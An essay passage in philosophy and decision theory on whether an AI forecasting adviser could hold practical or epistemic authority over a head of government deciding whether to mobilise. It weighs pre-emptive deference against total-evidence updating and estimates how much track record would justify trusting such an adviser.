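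A leader can get nearly all the benefit of the adviser's knowledge by treating its warnings as reasons to believe that an attack is coming. This helps the leader but is a difficulty for Raz, because the normal justification condition measures only how well people act. If the adviser could bind the leader, that might make a leader who tends to explain warnings away act on them, but it would also give part of the state's decision to whoever controls or can corrupt the system. The small gain doesn't seem worth that risk.

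### The standing to give orders

Other philosophers think the service conception leaves out something about the authority. Himma concludes that the normal justification condition fails both as a reason for an individual to accept someone as an authority and as an account of what makes a state legitimate. Only the first failure matters here, because an AI adviser does not claim to be a state.

Himma's conclusion is stronger than the leader needs. A leader can have an excellent reason to follow an adviser who has no right to give directions. Patients are often in this position. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, points out that someone who follows a doctor's advice lets the doctor decide, even though the doctor has given no command to obey. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, gives the example of a stranger who orders a smoker in the street to stop smoking.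 The stranger is probably right about the smoker's health, but the smoker may reasonably question the stranger's right to give the order.

Adams argues that a command demands deference, and that the person who issues it needs a justification as much as the person who defers. He holds that a practical authority must, among other conditions, be trustworthy and acknowledge the responsibility that comes with being able to change what other people have reason to do.

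A case from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano shows why such conditions might be needed. George, who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he knows he will do it worse than anyone else they could appoint. He slows production most effectively by doing as they direct, so the normal justification condition implies that the Nazis have authority over him. Under Adams's conditions, they have no such authority, because they are neither trustworthy nor willing to accept responsibility for what they make George do.

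Even a reliable AI adviser would have trouble meeting these conditions. Adams distinguishes the trust that an authority needs from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours could plan their day around his regular walk without his knowing. A leader who trusts an adviser because of its forecasting record relies on it in much the same way. Acknowledging responsibility is harder still. A chatbot can produce the sentence "I take responsibility", but a minister who says it can resign, apologise to the bereaved or face an inquiry. Engineers can retrain a system or switch it off, but that may fix the fault without anyone having answered for it.

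The company that built the system could accept responsibility in its place. But any standing to direct the leader would then seem to belong to the company. Giving a private firm the right to command a head of government would be worse than the outcome the conditions were meant to prevent.

Someone can change what others must do without having authority over them. In another of Adams's examples, a pedestrian who steps into a crosswalk gives drivers a duty to stop. A toddler could do the same, but would have no authority over the drivers. A traffic officer who orders them to stop also gives them a duty, but she does it by getting them to recognise that she means to bind them. Some of Raz's defenders would say that the Nazis do have the power to change George's duties, and lack only legitimacy. By the same reasoning, an adviser that failed Adams's tests might still bind the leader. This reasoning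 confuses the pedestrian's way of changing duties with the officer's.

Enoch makes this difference part of his account. To exercise authority, someone must intend to give others a reason to act, communicate that intention, and intend the reason to depend on their recognising the intention. The attempt must also succeed in the right way. Suppose a dictator's child gives people an order, and the father's government will attack them if they ignore it. The child succeeds in giving them a reason to act, but only because of the father's violence. Enoch admits he can say little in general about which ways of succeeding are right.

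An AI system's lack of intentions may not prevent it from having authority. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, argue that chatbots such as ChatGPT produce legal texts without intending anything, and they take this as evidence that law can be made without intention. They describe a 2023 case from Porto Alegre, Brazil, in which a city councillor gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt and received a complete draft law within seconds. The councillor put the draft to the 35-member council without saying where it came from, and the council adopted it.

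The Porto Alegre case shows that a law can be valid even when its drafter intended nothing. But the draft became law only when the councillors voted for it, and they meant to make a law, so the case does not show that ChatGPT had authority over the city. A leader who signs a mobilisation order that an AI adviser drafted is in the same position as the councillors.

Whether AI systems have intentions is disputed, and a flat denial is harder to defend for systems that plan and carry out long tasks. But the leader does not have to settle the matter. A human intelligence chief has intentions, but when she reports that an attack is coming, she means to inform the leader, and she has no authority to order the mobilisation. The AI adviser's report also serves to inform the leader. Phrasing its reports as orders would not give the system authority, just as it did not give the dictator's child authority.

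Enoch's account explains why advice is not a command, but not what would entitle an adviser to give one. Hershovitz (2011), in *The Role of Authority*, argues that being able to do what authorities do is not enough to make someone an authority. Authority belongs to roles such as chef, teacher and parent, and justifying it requires justifying the practice that contains the role. A head chef can give the other cooks orders because of how the kitchen works, even if one of them makes a better sauce. In most governments, an adviser's role is to inform the leader, who then decides. Anyone who wanted an AI system to direct the leader would have to justify a different form of government, and good forecasts would be only part of that case. If parliament passed a law requiring the leader to act on the system's warnings, the leader would have a duty to do so, but under parliament's authority rather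 than the system's.

### Could an AI system be an epistemic authority?

An adviser with no right to direct the leader may still be an epistemic authority on whether an attack is coming. The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that some AI systems might be such authorities, and Lange agrees in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). Both define epistemic authority by a source's superior position and reliability. On this view, the source need not believe what it reports or intend to communicate it.

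Lange adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, under which a source is an epistemic authority for a particular person, domain, time and purpose. The source must be substantially better placed than the person and able and prepared to help, and the person must correctly believe this. Authority in this sense varies from person to person, as it does for Raz, whereas Lange treats expertise as an absolute standard. A system that predicts invasions only moderately well could therefore be an epistemic authority for some leaders without being an expert. It would not yet be an authority for a leader who didn't believe it could help, even if its record was excellent.

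In support, Lange points to systems that read medical scans or assess financial risk. Some of them make fewer errors than human specialists in a narrow field, and the gap between system and user resembles the gap between expert and layperson. In both cases, the person relying on the advice often cannot follow the reasoning. Lange adds that these systems so clearly seem to serve as epistemic authorities already that any definition requiring an authority to have beliefs must be wrong. This will not persuade anyone who holds such a definition, since people also say that a thermometer tells them the temperature without concluding that it is an authority on the weather.

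In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue that accuracy does not make an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities and character. In their view, an expert must understand the subject and show intellectual abilities in judging it, and AI systems do neither. They also deny that a system's high accuracy obliges people to rely on its predictions. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow AI at most a "weak authority" in certain contexts.

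Understanding can matter a great deal in the border case. Suppose the adviser has learned that armies move blood supplies forward before they attack. The neighbour's generals find out that the adviser relies on this sign and start sending blood to every exercise. An analyst who understands why blood supplies were a reliable sign of attack can work out that they no longer are, while a system that had only learned the pattern would keep issuing warnings.

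But this is a difference in reliability when conditions change, so Hauswald and Lange can take it into account too. If two sources would be equally accurate in every situation the leader is likely to face, the leader has equal reason to believe either of them about the attack. The one that understands more would be a better authority only for a leader who also wanted to understand. The claim that AI systems lack understanding is also contestable. If the leader asked about the blood supplies and the adviser revised its forecast for the right reason, that would be some evidence against it.

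Ferrario and co-authors think that someone who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking forms a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. A leader with ten minutes to decide is unlikely to manage this, but an intelligence analyst who has worked with the system for years might. The leader could then defer to the analyst and the system as a pair. The analyst would know where the system tends to go wrong, and their career would depend on saying so.

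Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that epistemic authority requires responsibility, so large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cannot be epistemic authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. This argument has some merit. Adams notes that people put their reputation behind what they tell others. An intelligence chief who could lose her job over a careless warning has a reason to check it, which gives the leader some assurance.

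Still, a sailor can trust a tide table whose compilers are long dead because it has been right before, even though nobody will answer to her if it is wrong. Accountability gives people grounds to expect a source to be reliable, and a remedy when it isn't. A leader who can't hold an AI adviser accountable needs other evidence that it is reliable, but with that evidence, its forecast of an attack is a reason to believe one is coming. Mizrahi's requirement is more convincing as a condition on giving orders. If the mobilisation provokes a war, whoever ordered it owes the reservists' families an explanation, and a record of accurate forecasts would not be enough.

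## Should a more reliable adviser's judgement replace one's own?

The AI adviser's forecast gives the leader a reason to believe that an attack is coming, but the leader already believes the opposite. Suppose the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time on questions like this and the leader is right 70 per cent of the time. On the pre-emption view, the leader should be exactly as confident of an attack as the adviser's record warrants, and should give their own earlier opinion no weight. On the total-evidence view, the forecast is strong evidence, but the leader should combine it with everything else they know, including whatever made an attack seem unlikely.

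### From orders to beliefs

Raz applied pre-emption to what people do and left them free to think the authority was wrong. In a 2012 book on epistemic authority, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended pre-emption to belief. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, quotes her thesis that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" for believing something and does not simply add to them. This demands more than obedience, because a soldier can carry out an order he thinks is foolish but cannot believe a forecast he thinks is false.

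Zagzebski also adapted Raz's test of legitimacy. A person should treat someone as an epistemic authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. She still uses her own judgement to decide whom to believe, and she does not have to forget her other reasons. The leader at the border may remember that earlier exercises ended quietly, and may tell the cabinet so, but those memories should no longer affect how likely the leader thinks an attack is.

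Zagzebski treated belief as all or nothing. Jäger extends her thesis to degrees of confidence, so that someone who learns that an authority is 90 per cent confident should become 90 per cent confident too, whether they started at 10 per cent or at 80. Under pre-emption, the leader in the running example should therefore be 90 per cent confident of an attack.

### The track-record argument

Zagzebski's main argument for pre-emption, which Raz used before her, is that people who merely discount their own judgement still make mistakes at their usual rate whenever they overrule the authority.

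If an attack and a quiet ending are equally likely beforehand, and the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the leader's, then over 100 such questions both would be right on 63 and both wrong on three. Only the adviser would be right on 27, and only the leader on seven. A leader who always followed the adviser would get 90 right, while one who overruled it in a random half of their disagreements would get 80.

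The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks a layperson could do better than the expert by deferring unless she knows, or is certain, that the expert is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that laypeople are seldom in a position to know this, and that certainty is a poor substitute because they are often certain of things that are false, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. Hexsel is right that feeling certain is not enough, unless the layperson feels certain mostly on the seven questions that only the adviser gets wrong.

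Arnon Keren, who defends pre-emption on other grounds, points out that a layperson can avoid errors by suspending judgement on some of the disagreements. A leader who formed a belief only when the adviser agreed would be wrong three times in 100 instead of ten. But this leader would have no opinion on 34 of the questions, and would still have to decide what to do about the reserves, since waiting is one of the two options.

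The track-record argument is convincing against leaders who overrule a better adviser whenever they feel like it, but less convincing as an argument for pre-emption, because it is based only on whether answers are right or wrong. A leader could accept the adviser's answer every time and still let their own opinion affect how confident they are in it.

### Trust

Keren's own defence of pre-emption starts from what it means to trust someone's word. When a guide tells a walker that a bridge is safe, he invites her to trust him. Trust involves lowering one's guard. If the walker keeps weighing her own reasons for thinking the bridge unsafe, she is taking precautions against the guide being wrong, and to that extent she does not trust him.

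Jäger answers that this shows at most what people do when they trust completely, not whether they should. Trust comes in degrees, and the walker can be less vigilant without giving up vigilance altogether. Keren's argument also seems a poor fit for an AI adviser. The guide may be offended if the walker tests the planks first, but a leader who checks a system's forecast against the satellite images offends no one. If Adams is right that trust is more than reliance on a good record, the leader may never have trusted the system in Keren's sense.

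### Evidence that no longer counts

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend pre-emption using the idea of an undercutting defeater, which most philosophers already accept. An undercutting defeater is information that removes the support a piece of evidence gave to a belief, without being evidence that the belief is false. Grundmann gives an example in *Preemptive Authority*. Fred believes that some widgets are red because they look red. A trustworthy colleague then tells him that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer a reason to think so, however vivid the colour.

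On this account, an expert's opinion does the same to a layperson's own evidence. The expert has probably seen that evidence already and weighed it better. If the layperson adds it to the expert's verdict, her confidence will differ slightly from the expert's. But she has reason to think that the expert's confidence was the rational response to all the evidence, so hers is probably irrational. In Grundmann's example, a pupil learns from her teacher that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had that experience too, so she should stop relying on it.

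Grundmann limits this argument to cases where the pupil has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that several different responses to the evidence would be equally rational. He thinks laypeople who consult experts usually meet these conditions. His later book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, defends pre-emption at greater length. The Social Science Research Council describes the book's aim as taking expert authority seriously without exempting experts from rational scrutiny by laypeople.

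Lackey objects that a layperson could keep her own evidence and still give the expert's word so much weight that she ends up exactly as confident as the expert. Hexsel finds this hard to understand, because if the layperson's evidence has any weight, it should shift her confidence at least slightly away from the expert's.

But evidence can bear on a question and still add nothing to what someone already knows. If the leader reads an intelligence cable and then a summary of it, the summary should change nothing, although it would have been informative by itself. Similarly, the quiet exercises of past years are a reason to doubt that an attack is coming, but they are no reason to doubt the adviser's figure if the adviser has already allowed for them. A leader who considers all the evidence, including the fact that the adviser knows about those exercises, will arrive at the adviser's figure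 without excluding any of it.

Where Grundmann's conditions hold, the two views should give the same answer, and defenders of total evidence need not count anything twice. Their answers differ when the leader knows something that the adviser does not. This may be rare for a patient or a pupil, but heads of government often talk privately with one another.

### What a second judgement is worth

When the philosopher Joseph Bocheński was training as a pilot, his instructor asked him to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, he decided to cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. Bocheński eventually followed. Jäger, who retells the story, suggests that Bocheński's reasons were good and that the instructor had probably not considered them. Jäger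 accepts that pre-emption can be right when a layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable, but he rejects it as a general rule. Lackey thinks it is never right.

Constantin and Grundmann allow that laypeople should sometimes use their own evidence. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees no comet, she can believe her eyes. They explain that the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain, because the layperson now has a method of answering it that is at least as good. Jäger objects that the astronomer would also lose her authority if the layperson looked up and saw the comet, which seems strange given that the prediction was right. This consequence seems harmless if authority varies from question to question, as Raz thought, since the layperson doesn't need an astronomer to tell her what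 she can see. The leader, however, cannot directly observe whether an attack is coming tomorrow.

Several other philosophers have qualified pre-emption to allow for cases like these. Hauswald argues in *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* that some of the qualified versions cannot explain how a layperson could rationally continue to disagree with an authority.

Pre-emption is harder to defend when the adviser and the leader agree, a problem Jäger raised in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Suppose the leader already expected an attack before reading the forecast, from years of dealing with the neighbour's government. Learning that the adviser had reached the same conclusion would naturally make the leader more confident. On the pre-emption view, however, the leader should drop their own reasons and be 90 per cent confident, as if only the adviser had looked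 into it. The philosopher Katherine Dormandy uses probability theory to argue that this wastes evidence. If a layperson has a reason that is independent of the authority's opinion and consistent with it, the two together support the conclusion better than the opinion alone.

The running example supports Dormandy. The adviser and the leader agree on 66 of the 100 questions and are right on 63 of those, or about 95 per cent. On the 34 questions where they disagree, the adviser is right on 27, or about 79 per cent. The 90 per cent that pre-emption gives is correct on average, but it is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree.

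Odds make it easier to add further opinions. If an attack and a quiet ending start out equally likely, the adviser's warning makes an attack nine times as likely as not. Each dissent from someone who is right 70 per cent of the time divides those odds by 7/3. The leader's dissent reduces them to about 3.9 to one, or the 79 per cent already reached. If the defence minister also expects no attack, is as reliable as the leader and makes unrelated mistakes, the probability falls to about 62 per cent. If the same is true of the foreign minister, it falls to about 41 per cent, and the leader should think an attack less likely than not.

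If both answers start out equally likely, one dissenter can never reverse the better judge's answer, because the adviser's nine-to-one odds of being right outweigh the leader's seven to three. The track-record argument therefore works well for a leader and an adviser alone, but it fails once enough independent people disagree with the adviser, even if none of them is nearly as reliable.

Taking the leader's opinion into account also makes the forecast slightly more accurate. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. A leader who always adopted the adviser's 90 per cent would score 0.090. Using 95 per cent when the two agree and 79 per cent when they disagree would lower this to 0.084. But a leader who simply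 averaged the adviser's probability with their own would score 0.113, which is worse than copying the adviser.

Raz and Zagzebski are therefore right to warn against carelessly mixing one's own judgement with a more reliable adviser's, but wrong to reject all mixing. Including the leader's opinion brings a small gain, which disappears if the leader gives it too much weight. Whether people can find the right weight is a matter for experiments. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz go further in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, arguing that pre-emption is false under reasonable assumptions from reliabilism, the family of theories that explain justified belief by the reliability of its source.

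Jäger's other objection concerns understanding rather than accuracy. Good teachers usually want pupils to learn which of their own reasons were sound and how much each should count, rather than discard them and copy the answer. A leader who learned why the adviser discounted the earlier exercises would understand the situation better and have a better idea of what news should change the forecast. A defender of pre-emption can reply that the leader is free to study the adviser's reasons while taking its figure on authority. That is a fair answer for tonight's forecast, but a leader who never practises weighing the evidence will be poorly prepared to do so when the adviser breaks down.

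### When the difference changes the decision

Suppose that mobilising is justified only if the leader is at least 85 per cent confident that an attack is coming. A leader who accepts pre-emption is 90 per cent confident and mobilises, while one who combines the forecast with a contrary opinion is 79 per cent confident and waits. Both leaders think an attack is more likely than not, and they have the same adviser, doubts and view of the stakes.

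The opposite can happen when the leader and the adviser agree. Suppose the leader needs 92 per cent confidence to mobilise. Under pre-emption, the leader would be only 90 per cent confident and would wait, while under the total evidence view, the leader would be 95 per cent confident, which would justify mobilising.

These cases depend on where the threshold falls. A threshold of 85 per cent makes sense only if mobilising needlessly is almost six times as bad as failing to mobilise before an attack. That could be true if mobilising would probably start the war it was meant to prevent. If being caught unprepared is much more dangerous, the leader should mobilise at a probability well below one half, and both views lead to the same order. Even the 41 per cent probability that remains after three people have dissented might be enough to justify mobilising.

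### Shared mistakes

These figures assume that the adviser and the leader make unrelated mistakes. But a neighbour that disguises its preparations well may deceive them both, and a system trained on a government's past assessments may share its blind spots. In the table, the adviser is still right 90 per cent of the time and the leader 70 per cent, but they are both wrong on the same question more often.

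| Both wrong, per 1,000 questions | Disagreements | Adviser right when they disagree | Adviser right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (unrelated mistakes) | 340 | 79% | 95% |
| 50 | 300 | 83% | 93% |
| 75 | 250 | 90% | 90% |

When both are wrong on 75 questions in 1,000, the leader's opinion adds nothing, because the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time whether the leader agrees or not. One would expect this if the adviser had already used everything the leader knew and weighed it better. Here pre-emption gives the correct figure, and a leader who marked the forecast down to 79 per cent would be counting the same evidence twice. If the two shared even more mistakes, the leader's disagreement would make the warning slightly more credible, because the leader would usually agree with the adviser when it was wrong.

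If the government has kept a long enough record of the leader's and the adviser's forecasts, someone can look up how often the adviser was right when the two disagreed, so the leader doesn't have to settle the question by philosophical argument.

Ministers' opinions need the same care. If the defence and foreign ministers expect no attack because the leader told them so, all three count as one dissenter, and the probability of an attack stays at 79 per cent. If the three share a single opinion half the time and judge independently the other half, their unanimous dissent lowers the probability only to about 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if they always judge independently. Cabinets that have already discussed a question with the head of government are unlikely to contain three independent judges.

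The even starting odds matter too. If only one exercise in ten had ever turned into an attack, and the system were right 90 per cent of the time about both attacks and exercises, its warning would raise the probability of an attack to just 50 per cent. The leader's dissent would lower it to about 30 per cent. An adviser that reports its own probability may already have allowed for the starting odds, in which case the leader should not allow for them again.

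### Evidence that the adviser lacks

The adviser has no record of the foreign minister's private call offering to withdraw the troops. The philosopher Adam Elga distinguishes an expert, whose probability one should adopt as it stands, from a "guru" like this adviser, who is a better judge but lacks some of one's evidence. One should adopt the probability that a guru would give after taking that evidence into account.

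For a leader who treats the adviser as an expert, P(attack | adviser's probability is x) = x. For one who treats it as a guru, P(attack | adviser's probability given the call is x) = x. Neither formula requires the adviser to have a mind. *Deference Done Right* includes objective chances and one's own future opinions among the experts to which people might wish to defer.

If governments that are about to attack make such offers half as often as governments that are not, the call lowers the probability of an attack from 90 per cent to about 82 per cent (from odds of nine to one to 4.5 to one). If the threshold is 85 per cent, that would be enough to keep the reserves at home. But the leader would have to know how often attackers make such offers, and the adviser is the better judge of questions like that. It would be better to tell the adviser about the call and ask for a new forecast. If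 secrecy rules this out, the leader has to guess how the call would have changed the adviser's forecast.

Elga's rule partly fits each view. The leader contributes a piece of evidence, as total evidence requires, but sets aside his or her own opinion about whether an attack is coming, as pre-emption requires. That seems right if the adviser has considered everything the leader's opinion rests on except the call.

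Lange thinks people are especially likely to miss cases like this with AI systems. Because a system has generally performed well, its users may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, which warns listeners to be careful, but a system may give no such sign. It may also give an answer without reasons, so a doctor who drops her own reasons for a diagnosis is left with none.

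Lange therefore proposes a total-evidence view for AI, on which a system's output adds to the user's reasons rather than replacing them. But the rule he derives from this view is to defer unless an exception applies, such as having evidence that the system probably did not consider. A leader who disagreed with the adviser but had no such evidence would defer. In that case, Lange's rule is hard to distinguish from pre-emption.

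### Doubts about the adviser

Philosophers often test pre-emption with the case of a doctor who has always given good advice and one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski says that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann argues that the patient can't do this on the basis of her own medical opinions. If the doctor's judgement has deprived those opinions of any weight, she can't use them against the doctor, just as Fred couldn't use the redness of the widgets against his colleague. She needs reasons from outside medicine, such as the disagreement of other doctors or a contradiction in what the doctor says.

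The total-evidence view gives a simpler answer. The patient was already almost certain that nobody should take so many pills, and even a very reliable doctor is more likely to have misspoken than to be right about that. But Grundmann has a good reason to distrust this kind of certainty, because true claims can seem absurd to people who don't know the subject. If a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, it could stand about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, but most people would guess that it would still lie almost flat. A leader who finds a warning absurd may be right, like the patient, or wrong, like someone guessing about the rope.

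The patient's problem is partly that she cannot be sure how good her doctor is. The calculations for the leader left out this uncertainty by taking the adviser's 90 per cent as given. Sofia Bokros's formal model, which Lange cites in support of total-evidence views, accounts for it. The leader takes a weighted average of the adviser's probability and his or her own, where the weight on the adviser's is the probability that the adviser is the better judge of the question.

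At the border, the adviser puts the probability of an attack at 90 per cent and the leader puts it at 30. If the leader is 95 per cent sure that the adviser is the better judge, the leader's revised probability is 87 per cent. If the leader is only 80 per cent sure, it is 78. Complete deference is right only for someone who has no doubt about the adviser, and Bokros thinks people should hardly ever be so certain. She adds that laypeople who consult a recognised expert should usually be close enough to certain that their own opinions make very little difference.

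Bokros's model assumes that the leader has no evidence that the adviser lacks, so it cannot capture the value of a second opinion. An average of their two estimates always falls between them. If the adviser put the chance of an attack at 90 per cent and the leader independently put it at 70, averaging with a weight of 95 per cent on the adviser's estimate would give 89 per cent. Two independent judgements that both favour an attack should instead give 95 per cent.

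Within its limits, though, the model shows how much depends on the leader's confidence in the adviser. To reach the 85 per cent needed to mobilise, the leader at the border would have to be about 92 per cent sure that the adviser is the better judge. A leader who has only the developer's word for the adviser's record is not justified in being that sure.

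## How could a leader know that an AI adviser judges better?

The leader at the border had to be about 92 per cent sure that the adviser was the better judge before the warning could justify mobilising. Raz also thought that nobody has authority unless those subject to it can find out that following it would serve them better, and that the matter is not one they should decide for themselves. Otherwise, they would follow the right body only by luck. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, calls this the knowability condition. It requires that people can form reliable beliefs through reasonable inquiry, not that they can be certain. Raz expected people to inquire further the more an authority would improve their decisions.

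An adviser with no right to direct the leader must meet a similar condition, because deciding to believe the better forecaster doesn't help a leader who can't tell which one is better.

### Placani's objections

Placani doubts that people can satisfy the condition. One of her objections relies on Raz's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means acting on the assumption that it is true. In an example she takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone believes that a tall ladder is stable but won't rely on it until she has checked, because so much depends on it. Conversely, a scientist may base her research on a theory she doubts. Placani argues that if people do better by treating an authority's directives as binding, they have a reason to act as if it were legitimate, but no reason to believe that it is. If the authority turns out not to be legitimate, their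 mistake may explain why they obeyed, but can't justify it.

This objection seems weak. For Raz, an authority is legitimate mostly because it helps people act on their reasons, so evidence that it helps is also evidence that it is legitimate. Placani can point out that Raz did not think his two conditions were always enough, but they fall short only where some further moral consideration counts against the authority. The ladder is still a good model for the leader. A leader may believe on slight evidence that the adviser is excellent, but should test it before risking an army on its advice.

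Her objection about incommensurable values is harder to answer. The independence condition weighs acting correctly against deciding for oneself, but sometimes the two have no common measure. Raz conceded the "uncomfortable" result that it is then undetermined whether people are subject to the authority. The leader may face this problem if voters have a claim to the judgement of the person they elected. Even perfect statistics about the adviser would not settle how much accuracy should be given up to honour that claim.

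Placani also objects that Raz never fully explains what "right reason" is or how people can identify it. People with different values and traditions will disagree about what the right decision would have been, and so about whether the authority reached it. The authority's legitimacy depends on how often it is right, and pre-emption makes this even harder to judge, because someone who has stopped weighing the reasons for and against a directive may not notice that it was wrong.

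How strong this objection is depends on what the AI adviser is asked. If it forecasts an attack within a week, the leader will know by the end of the week whether the forecast was right. If it recommends mobilising the reserves and the leader does so, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and people who agree about all the facts may still disagree about whether the risk was worth taking. It is therefore much easier to assess the adviser's record on forecasts than on recommendations, and good forecasts are only partial evidence of good recommendations.

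### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone with no expertise can choose between two experts who disagree. She could try to judge the issue herself, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this extremely unpromising because the experts' training gives them an advantage. She could instead judge the experts, and Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence for doing so: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, assessments by people who can judge expertise (including qualifications), the experts' interests and biases, and their past record. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends much the same list to policymakers.

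A novice usually can't check experts' premises, but Goldman thinks a novice can notice when one of two experts rebuts every point and the other leaves some unanswered. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too. Chatbots are fluent whether or not they are right, so a leader should give even less weight to how well an AI adviser argues.

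Goldman uses probability theory to work out when the agreement of a second expert should count. Suppose expert X believes hypothesis H, and Y then agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds of H by

P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is false).

A guru's blind follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80 per cent of the time, if he is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. If an AI adviser warns of an attack, the leader could ask a second AI system. If that system confirms 80 per cent of the adviser's correct warnings but only 40 per cent of its false ones, its agreement doubles the odds of an attack. But two systems that learned from the same text may be as likely to confirm each other's mistakes as each other's correct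 judgments, in which case the second system's agreement adds no evidence.

Goldman illustrates the influence of interests with a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A leader should expect a similar bias when a developer reports on its own system, because even an honest developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

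Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of all. He argues that a novice can use it because a question she can't answer now may become easy for her later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. A novice who repeatedly sees an expert's predictions come true can infer that the expert knows something, even if she never learns how the expert knows it.

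Some of Goldman's examples involve questions with so many possible answers that a lucky guess can't explain success, as when engineers first landed a spacecraft on the moon. The leader's question has only two possible answers. Someone tossing a coin would get about half of such questions right, so a few correct warnings are weak evidence that an AI adviser judges better than the leader.

### How many crises would be enough?

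Suppose the leader wants to find out whether one adviser, which is right 90 per cent of the time, is really better than another, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Statisticians usually plan such a comparison so that it has only a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference between equally good advisers, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p̄ is their average, the number of cases for each adviser is

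n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

which comes to 199.

The leader may care more about how often the adviser fails badly, for instance by reporting no threat on the eve of an attack. If it fails at a rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. An adviser with no failures in 30 cases might therefore still fail one time in ten. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the leader needs about 300 cases without a failure, or about 470 if the adviser fails once.

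| What the leader wants to establish | Comparable cases needed |
|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, against 70% for another judge | 62 for each |
| Right 90% of the time, against 80% for another judge | 199 for each |
| Right 90% of the time, against 85% for another judge | about 690 for each |
| Fails less than 10% of the time | about 30, with no failures |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | about 300, with no failures |

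The International Crisis Behavior project, a standard dataset in the study of war, lists roughly 500 international crises since the end of the First World War, or about five a year. At that rate, collecting 199 cases would take about 40 years, even if every crisis resembled the leader's. Many are very different, and developers replace their systems long before 40 years have passed.

The leader's record is even shorter. To compare the leader with the adviser, we would need the leader's record on 62 similar crises too, but few heads of government face more than a handful. So nobody could have measured the leader's 70 per cent accuracy on crises alone.

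But these standards are stricter than a decision requires. Researchers use them to avoid announcing effects that don't exist, whereas the leader only has to be 92 per cent sure that the adviser is the better judge. Suppose the leader is right 70 per cent of the time, and at first thinks the adviser is equally likely to be right 70 or 90 per cent of the time. If the adviser gets 18 of 20 comparable cases right, the leader can be about 91 per cent sure that it is the better judge, and one more correct answer raises this to 93 per cent. About 20 crises could therefore be enough, if the leader can find 20 that are comparable. Smaller differences remain hard to detect. If the two equally likely figures were 80 and 90 per cent, the same 18 out of 20 would make the leader only 68 per cent sure of the higher one.

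### Substitutes for crises

A government can score the adviser on smaller questions whose answers become known every week, such as whether a neighbour will recall its ambassador or move a brigade. This soon produces hundreds of results, but raw accuracy can mislead. If one military exercise in ten leads to an attack, a system that always predicts a quiet ending is right 90 per cent of the time. Brier scores can mislead too. A system that put the chance of attack at 10 per cent every time would score 0.090 on those exercises. A leader would get the same score on evenly balanced questions by putting a 90 per cent probability on each answer from an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time. The government should therefore compare the adviser with a simple rule that uses past frequencies as its forecasts on the same questions.

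Three hundred answers also provide less evidence than 300 independent cases if they come in groups of ten, each group about a single dispute. An adviser that misreads a dispute will tend to get several questions about it wrong. If the correlation between errors in the same group is 0.5, the 300 answers provide about as much information as 55 independent ones.

An adviser's good score will carry over to a crisis only if the adviser uses the same skill there as on the questions it was scored on. A neighbour planning a surprise attack tries much harder to deceive than one recalling an ambassador, and may fake the signs that usually predict its movements. The leader can partly test whether the skill carries over by checking whether the adviser's accuracy holds up as the questions become more serious. An adviser that predicts brigade movements well but mobilisations badly will probably do even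 worse on invasions. Lange says users should not defer to a system on questions outside its validated domain, and invasions may well be outside it.

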